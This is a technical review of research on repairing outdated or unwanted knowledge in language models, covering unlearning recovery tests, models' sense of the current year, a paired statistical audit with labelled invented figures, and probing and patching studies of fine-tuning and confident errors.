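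They measured the result by comparing the model with the original, after giving both the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the remaining facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the remaining facts}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact. One method trained the model on wrong answers to the questions, which resembles correcting a fact by teaching a different answer, and the original answers were still recoverable. The rate includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it would be above zero even for a model that had lost all of the facts.

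Deeb and Roger checked that the retraining did not teach the missing answers. They invented birth years for random names and retrained a model that had never seen them. The model got at most 31.2% right, not far above chance. They also taught a model these birth years by fine-tuning and then used three unlearning methods to remove them. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, although this result comes from only one dataset.

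A low recovery rate still doesn't prove removal, because a model could hide each fact in a different way, and retraining on some would then not release the others. Recovery isn't always evidence that a fact was hidden, either. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that, in a simple model that reports features of its input, a silenced output must distinguish inputs that have the feature from those that don't, not just grow larger. Likewise, a former coach's name should return only for the right club. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most of 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers left the information recoverable, but so did retraining from a pretrained model, because general features learned in pretraining remained.

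The test works well for abstention training. A developer can retrain the model on the correct answers to four fifths of the questions it now declines, then measure how many of the remaining fifth it answers correctly. If it does as well as the original model does after the same retraining, the abstentions were hiding knowledge the model still had.

Outdated answers need a different version of this test. The old facts should still be in the weights, so training the model to name some former office-holders would bring back others even after a sound repair. A more informative test would be to train the model briefly on unrelated questions and then ask it who holds the corrected posts, without giving a date. If the old names return, the repair was shallow. None of the studies above tried this.

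### Two answers to what year it is

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely two outside tests of the same thing can disagree. It measures the year a model treats as the present in two ways. The stated year is the average of the model's answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The implied year is based on which verb the model is likely to use after phrases such as "In 1960 there". "Was" or "were" places the year in the past, while "is", "are" or "will" places it in the present or future. The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past forms.

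The implied year and the stated year agree in an ordinary assistant but come from different stages of training. Across 13 pretrained models, the implied year was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average, so it is also convenient for estimating a cutoff. The stated year was unreliable at that stage. For OLMo 2 1B, it averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 2023 for every prompt.

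The researchers then tried to change the year with a system prompt. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with the sentence "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, and tested it with 2023 replaced by each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the new one in 94.6% of these 351 trials, but the implied year matched in only 1.7%, or six trials. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, and would have matched in one trial even if it had never changed. Without this fine-tuning, the stated year matched in 50.7% of trials and the implied year in 1.4%.

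The researchers also tried changing the weights. In one experiment, they fine-tuned on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount. In others, they edited the weights directly, using ROME to change the stated year and a related method, MEMIT, to change the link between years and verb tenses.

| Target year | Shifted training data: stated | Implied | ROME: stated | Implied | MEMIT: stated | Implied |
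|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2022 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

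Shifting the training data always moved the stated year to within a year of the target. It also seems to have moved the implied year for 2029, 2041 and 2058, but that result is weaker than it looks. The researchers scored how well the model's tenses fitted the target across the full range of years. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gave past and non-past forms equal probability in every year would score about 0.69. The model trained for 2041 scored 1.24, so its tenses fitted poorly overall, although its implied year was only one year off. The MEMIT edits scored 0.10 or less but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

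Other models varied a lot. These are the shares of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly when the system prompt gave the year:

| Model | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

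So the implied year is not always as fixed as it was in OLMo 2 1B. Qwen3.5 27B matched more than half the targets, and in Gemma 3 4B the implied year matched more often than the stated one. Averaging may explain some of the low figures for the stated year, since one stray answer among ten prompts can shift the average by a year or more. Larger models did not consistently do better.

In terms of the three outcomes, a date in the system prompt mostly compensates for the failure. The model gives the right year when asked, but much of its other behaviour can still reflect the year it learned in training. A developer who tested only by asking for the year would miss this.

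The study doesn't show that the implied year causes outdated answers. The researchers asked fine-tuned OLMo 2 models for the latest holders of 18 recurring titles, such as the most recent Olympic host city. The models declined to answer 54% of these questions and gave a current answer to 25%. But the researchers did not repeat the questions after shifting the implied year, so it is unknown whether correcting it would lead a model to name newer holders.

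They did not test preference training as a way to change the year. They measured OLMo 2 7B before and after its DPO stage and found little change in either year, but that stage was part of the model's general training. It is still unknown whether preference training on mirrored pairs of dated questions would change the implied year.

### An audit of 500 questions

Suppose a developer tests the same 500 dated questions under six conditions (all figures in this audit are invented). The original model attempts every question. The 95% interval for an error rate $p$ on $n$ questions is approximately

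$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is never wider than ±4.4 points for 500 questions.

| Condition | Wrong answers | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 200 | 40% | 35.7–44.3% |
| Retrieval | 75 | 15% | 11.9–18.1% |
| Preference training | 110 | 22% | 18.4–25.6% |
| Both | 45 | 9% | 6.5–11.5% |
| Both, with outdated documents | 180 | 36% | 31.8–40.2% |
| Preference training, with answers forced | 190 | 38% | 33.7–42.3% |

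These intervals are a poor way to compare two conditions, because they ignore the fact that the questions are the same. An exact McNemar test uses only the questions whose result changed. If the two conditions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. If $n$ questions changed and $m$ is the larger of the two counts, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

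$$p = 2\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

with a maximum of 1. Fasolino's study has a good example of what this can reveal. In an earlier version, a rounding error meant that the condition with supposedly clean passages always contained one false passage. Between that condition and a truly clean one, 14 answers went from right to wrong and one went the other way, which gives p = 0.001. Random variation has no reason to favour one direction so strongly. After the repair, only one answer differed, and p was 1. Running the same condition twice is a cheap way to find such mistakes.

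These are the paired results for the audit:

| Comparison | No longer wrong | Newly wrong | Change in error rate (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy → retrieval | 140 | 15 | −25 points (−29.4 to −20.6) | < 0.001 |
| No remedy → preference training | 122 | 32 | −18 points (−22.6 to −13.4) | < 0.001 |
| No remedy → preference training, answers forced | 60 | 50 | −2 points (−6.1 to +2.1) | 0.39 |
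| Retrieval → both | 42 | 12 | −6 points (−8.8 to −3.2) | < 0.001 |
| Preference training → both, with outdated documents | 20 | 90 | +14 points (+10.1 to +17.9) | < 0.001 |
| No remedy → both, with outdated documents | 35 | 15 | −4 points (−6.7 to −1.3) | 0.007 |

The last row shows why pairing matters. The separate intervals for 40% and 36% overlap, but the paired test still finds a difference.

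Retrieval clearly reduced errors, but that doesn't show that the model itself changed. The preference-trained model has an error rate of 9% with search and 22% without it, so 13 points of the improvement depend on the retrieved documents.

Preference training also reduced wrong answers, but most of the reduction disappears when the model has to answer every question. Suppose it declined 100 questions and got 80 of them wrong when forced to answer. Those 80 account for most of the 90 errors that training seemed to correct, so training mostly hid these errors. The model mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly, which is useful. Comparing it with the original model when both answer the same share of questions would show whether training improved its choice of which to decline. But the audit gives no good evidence that training improved the model's knowledge or its ranking of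 correct answers.

A p-value of 0.39 doesn't prove that nothing changed, since the interval includes a true reduction of up to 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 2 points would require about 4,300 questions if results changed on 22% of them, as they did here. The 110 changed results aren't by themselves evidence of learning, because Faghih and colleagues saw results change on nearly as large a share of questions from rewording alone.

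The most serious problem for a developer about to release the system is that the trained model's error rate was 14 points higher with outdated documents than with no documents. Training had taught the model to decline some questions it couldn't answer from memory, but an old page led it to answer many of them wrongly. The developer should read the 90 new errors to see how many gave the old fact without its date. If most did, the next repair should be a date filter or training on outdated pages rather than more preference pairs for questions without documents.

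These calculations all treat the questions as independent. If the 500 questions cover only 100 clubs, with five dates each, a single gap in the model's knowledge can produce five errors, and the intervals should be wider than calculated. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole clubs instead of single questions, much as Fasolino resampled the 37 distinct questions instead of every run. The audit also covers only the wordings, languages and dates in the test. Before saying that any error has been removed, the developer should repeat the forced-answer comparison on reworded questions and on posts left out of training.

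## Looking inside the model for the failure

Testing a model's answers can catch an old error when it returns, but a model that passes every test may still contain the cause of the error. A developer with access to the weights can look for that cause by comparing the model's internal computations before and after a fix. The usual tools are probes, which read information from those computations, and activation patching, which alters them to see how the answer changes.

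A language model processes text in layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, the token's internal state, and each layer updates that state by adding to its numbers. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per state. The model computes its next word from the last token's final state.

### A small example of each tool

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in a state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

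$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the state, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant, and $\sigma$ the same function as in the DPO loss. Suppose states had only two numbers and a developer wanted to detect facts that had changed since the training cutoff (all figures are invented). Two questions about changed facts produce the states (2, 1) and (3, 0), and two about unchanged facts produce (0, 1) and (1, 2). With weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of −1, the probe separates the two groups, because the totals are positive for the changed facts (0.5 and 2) and negative for the unchanged ones (−1.5 and −1). A new question with the state (2.5, 2) gets a total of 0.5, which $\sigma$ converts to a 62% probability that the fact has changed.

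Real states have thousands of numbers, so a probe can separate almost any small set of examples by chance. The developer therefore has to test it on facts that were not in the probe's training data. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Patching can show whether a state affects the answer. Niwa and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and the same words with 2020. The right answers are Real Madrid and Juventus. They saved the state at the end of Ronaldo's name from the 2010 prompt and put it in the same place while the model processed the 2020 prompt. One way to measure the effect is

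$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{2020}}{d_{2010} - d_{2020}}$$

where $d$ is the model's raw score for Real Madrid minus its raw score for Juventus. If $d$ is 4 for the 2010 prompt, −2 for the 2020 prompt and 1 after the patch (invented figures), the recovery is 0.5.

In all four models, the patch raised the score of the answer for the copied year, lowered the score of the answer for the other year, and hardly affected answers for years besides these two. Niwa and colleagues also tried a general adjustment for the year, estimated from other subjects. It reproduced at most about a quarter of the patch's effect, so the state mostly carries information about that particular subject in that year.

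The year also reaches the last token directly, and the effects of this path and the path through the name are roughly additive. The path through the name provided 64–75% of the combined effect for questions about who held which position, but only 20–46% for questions about sports teams. A developer who wants to know why a model ignores the year should therefore check both paths.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

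*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO training against toxic language. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then found the 128 components in the weights that best matched it. When active, many of these components make insults or obscenities more likely. DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke such language.

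DPO barely changed the toxic components. Small changes across earlier layers shifted the model's internal states so that they activated these components less. When the researchers multiplied the weights that activate seven of the components by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. This shows that the model could still produce toxic text, but it is weaker evidence that DPO worked mainly by avoiding those components, because a tenfold increase could produce toxic text however DPO worked.

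Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they changed only the activity of the 256 most toxic components, to match the levels seen after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% or less in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Most of the effect came from small changes across all components of the same kind. Just over half of these components contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more.

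The weights still changed very little, so the finding that DPO left the old ability in place looks sound. But checking a repair by inspecting only a few suspicious components would miss most of what training did.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning often adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which they call a wrapper, on top of existing abilities. They trained small models to count letters, then fine-tuned them to count only "b". Some of the fine-tuning data always had one more "b" than "a", so a model could count "a" and add one. After fine-tuning on such data at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability to count "a". A probe could still read the number of "a"s from the model's internal states. Higher learning rates sometimes caused deeper changes.

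They also fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. The cleanest comparison is between two of these models and one that had never seen twists in training, because all three wrote twists in 12% of stories before retraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models reached 56% and 44%, while the comparison model reached 31%, so the two had evidently kept some of the old ability. Four other models still wrote twists in 31–69% of stories before any retraining, so the first fine-tuning had not even hidden the behaviour in them.

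None of these three studies concerns factual errors. A repaired model should keep the old fact for questions about the past, so finding the former coach's name in it does not show that the repair failed. The developer needs to know whether, when the question is about the present, the model still favours the former coach until a later step overrides this.

### Repeating the comparison on facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared how pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B judge whether simple statements are true, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from the true statement to the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded which copies moved the answer towards "TRUE".

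For Llama, the maps before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The maps are coarse, because the researchers rounded the effects and set the weaker half of the range to zero. At single points, the maps still differed by up to half of the scale. It is also unsurprising that ordinary post-training left these computations mostly unchanged, since it is not meant to change facts such as where Paris is.

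States copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained version almost always worked, but states copied the other way often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old way of representing facts and added new ones.

Probes transferred well too. A probe trained to recognise true statements in the pretrained Llama was 95.9% accurate on city statements in the chat version, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the chat version. Across six sets of statements, the two probes' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. A developer can therefore reasonably try one probe on a model before and after a fix. The signal for refusing harmful requests transferred poorly. Adding the chat version's own signal made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the pretrained model's signal made it refuse only 8%. Declining to answer a factual question is different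 from refusing a harmful request, so a probe for abstention would need its own transfer test.

Du and colleagues' cross-model patching could be used to examine a repaired fact. The developer copies states from the repaired model's middle layers into the original model (copying from the last layers would simply transfer the answer), then runs the original's remaining layers. If the original now outputs the present coach's name, the repair has changed the earlier computation. If it still outputs the former coach's name, the repair may act only in later layers, much like a wrapper, or the original may be unable to use the repaired model's new representations. To check for the second possibility, the developer can run the same test on facts that the repair did not touch. None of the studies here tried this on an outdated fact.

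A model's internal states could also help to show whether it has lost a fact or only stopped producing it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the errors that appear after training on unfamiliar facts as forgetting, and measures that forgetting by the model's accuracy on facts it knew before. Accuracy alone can't distinguish forgetting a fact from failing to produce it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) cites evidence that a model's internal states may indicate the truth even when its answer is false, and uses those states to choose training data. A developer who does the same should evaluate the trained model by another method, because training on examples selected by a probe of those states can teach the model the probe's mistakes.

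### Confident errors after post-training

Many systems use a model's uncertainty to decide when to search or decline to answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this signal becomes less reliable after post-training. They asked five pretrained models and their post-trained versions up to 22,267 factual questions each, and counted the wrong answers in which the model gave the tokens an average probability of at least 95%.

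| Model | Right, pretrained | Right, post-trained | Confident errors, pretrained | Confident errors, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 104 | 2,061 |

Part of the increase comes from the chat format. When given the same plain prompts as their pretrained versions, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The exact multiples are uncertain, because Qwen3 8B made 1,768 confident errors in one comparison and 924 in another, but the post-trained models made more in every comparison.

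Asking a model the same question again doesn't help much. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that a model had answered confidently but wrongly, the post-trained models repeated the same false name in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models and 0.51 in post-trained ones.

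Huang and colleagues looked for where the confidence arises by applying the model's final output step to its earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In Mistral 7B, the eventual answer began to score above the alternatives only in about the last 15% of layers. Confident right and wrong answers developed in nearly the same way, so the lens gave no early warning of errors. However, the lens shows only which word each internal state makes most likely, and a trained probe might find information that the lens misses.

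They also changed DPO to limit how far training can push the chosen and rejected answers apart. In Mistral 7B, with repeated passes through the training data, this version produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. F-DPO, from Chaduvula and colleagues, instead pushes such pairs much further apart, and it reduced errors overall. Both results could hold if stronger training makes a model right more often but more confident when it is wrong. A developer who uses confidence to decide when to trigger a search should therefore measure confident errors separately from total errors.

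### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a signal specific to outdated knowledge. They asked six chat models 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who coached a team or owned a company in a given year. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. For each model, the researchers trained a probe to recognise from the model's internal state at the start of the answer whether the fact had changed since the cutoff.

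A probe meant to detect whether a fact has changed can score well just by detecting late years, because a question about 2025 is more likely to involve a recent change than one about 2015. With all years included, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. These fell to between 0.83 and 0.95 when the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. This restriction may not remove the problem entirely, because a fact has had more time to change by 2026 than by 2024. Comparing changed and unchanged facts within a single year would be a stricter test.

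Another test gave two models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs, and each model's own probe scored the questions. For Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, whose cutoffs were a year apart, the probability that Llama 2's score was higher was 0.998. Across twelve pairs of models, this probability was at least 0.975. The familiarity of the subject can't explain the difference, since the questions were identical. But each probe had learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff, so two probes that treated different years as "late" could also have produced this pattern.

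A model's training data can't include a coach's departure that happened after training ended. The probe more likely detects that the model's information about a position is old for the year in the question, or that a change was due. Either signal would help decide when to search.

The probe also seems to detect more than the names of former office-holders. Elbadry and colleagues use "anachronism" only for answers that name someone who had left the post before the cutoff, when the right answer has not changed since the cutoff. The term doesn't cover naming someone still in office at the cutoff, even if that person took over after the year in the question, or using a modern word or attitude in a historical text. The probes gave these anachronisms negative scores on average in all six models, whereas answers that named the same kind of former holder for a fact that had changed since the cutoff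 got positive scores.

### What uncertainty misses

On the same questions, methods based on uncertainty or on whether an answer seemed correct had average AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.57. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot detect outdated knowledge. This conclusion is too strong, because the comparison tested whether the methods could identify changed facts, not wrong answers. In the full dataset, wrong answers about unchanged facts made up 50% to 84% of all cases, depending on the model. A method that flagged every error would flag these too, so it would appear poor at identifying changed facts.

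Their other results are better evidence of the practical problem. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible words, averaged 1.12 for right answers, 1.99 for outdated answers that named someone who had left by the cutoff, and 2.93 for confabulations. A filter that flagged the most uncertain answers missed 55% of these outdated answers on average, and 31% of them were more confident than a typical right answer.

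A system that searches only when the model is uncertain will therefore leave many outdated answers uncorrected. Abstention training can reinforce those answers if it marks a question as known because the model keeps giving the same name, and so can the confidence-based preference pairs of Tian and colleagues. Until a better trigger is available, it is safer to search whenever a question concerns a fact that can change, whatever the model's confidence.

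The probe might be that trigger. Elbadry and colleagues state that using it to decide when to search gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but their results include no figures for this. A developer would also have to train the probe on dated facts for each model and check it on kinds of fact beyond the four in the study.

The near-chance detector in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* doesn't contradict these results, because it was meant to detect parametric temporal conflict, where the newer fact is in the weights but the model favours the older one. Elbadry and colleagues' probe is meant to detect changes after the cutoff, when the newer fact is almost certainly missing. Temporal conflicts were also rare, at 2–7% of the test questions, so that detector had few examples to learn from. Software could use a working conflict detector to determine when to add a date to the prompt. A detector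 of later changes, the only one of the two kinds to show promise so far, could be used to determine when to search.

### Limits of internal evidence

A model may not use the information that a probe can read. Elbadry and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal states when it gave outdated answers about heads of government and when it gave correct ones, then removed that difference at one layer. This changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% from three other models. Adding a large amount of the difference lowered the score of the outdated name in all five models tested. Amplifying this signal can therefore influence an answer, but the models seem to depend on it very little in normal use.

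Patching results also depend on the set-up. Niwa and colleagues had their models complete plain sentences. For questions about positions, copying the state at the subject's name raised the right answer's score by 59–77% of the difference between the two years. Elbadry and colleagues tested the chat version of one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a recovery of only 0.01 at the name and 0.97 at the last token. They attribute the difference between their own models to chat formatting. Formatting could plausibly explain the difference between the two studies too, since Du and colleagues found that post-training barely moved the important locations when the prompts stayed the same. Developers should therefore patch a model in the format that users will see.

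A successful patch does not show where to repair the model, either. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, copying a state at certain early layers changed the preferred name in only 1–9% of conflicts. Yet adding the average effect of a date at those layers corrected at least as many test conflicts as adding it at the layer where patching worked best (45% versus 32% for Mistral 7B). A patch can also create a combination of states that no real prompt would produce, so its effect may not reflect how the model normally reaches an answer.

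Outsiders can't run any of these tests on models that companies offer only through an app or a programming interface, because they can't read or change the models' internal states. The evidence here therefore comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The companies could run the same comparisons on their own models, but anyone else judging a closed system must rely on its answers.
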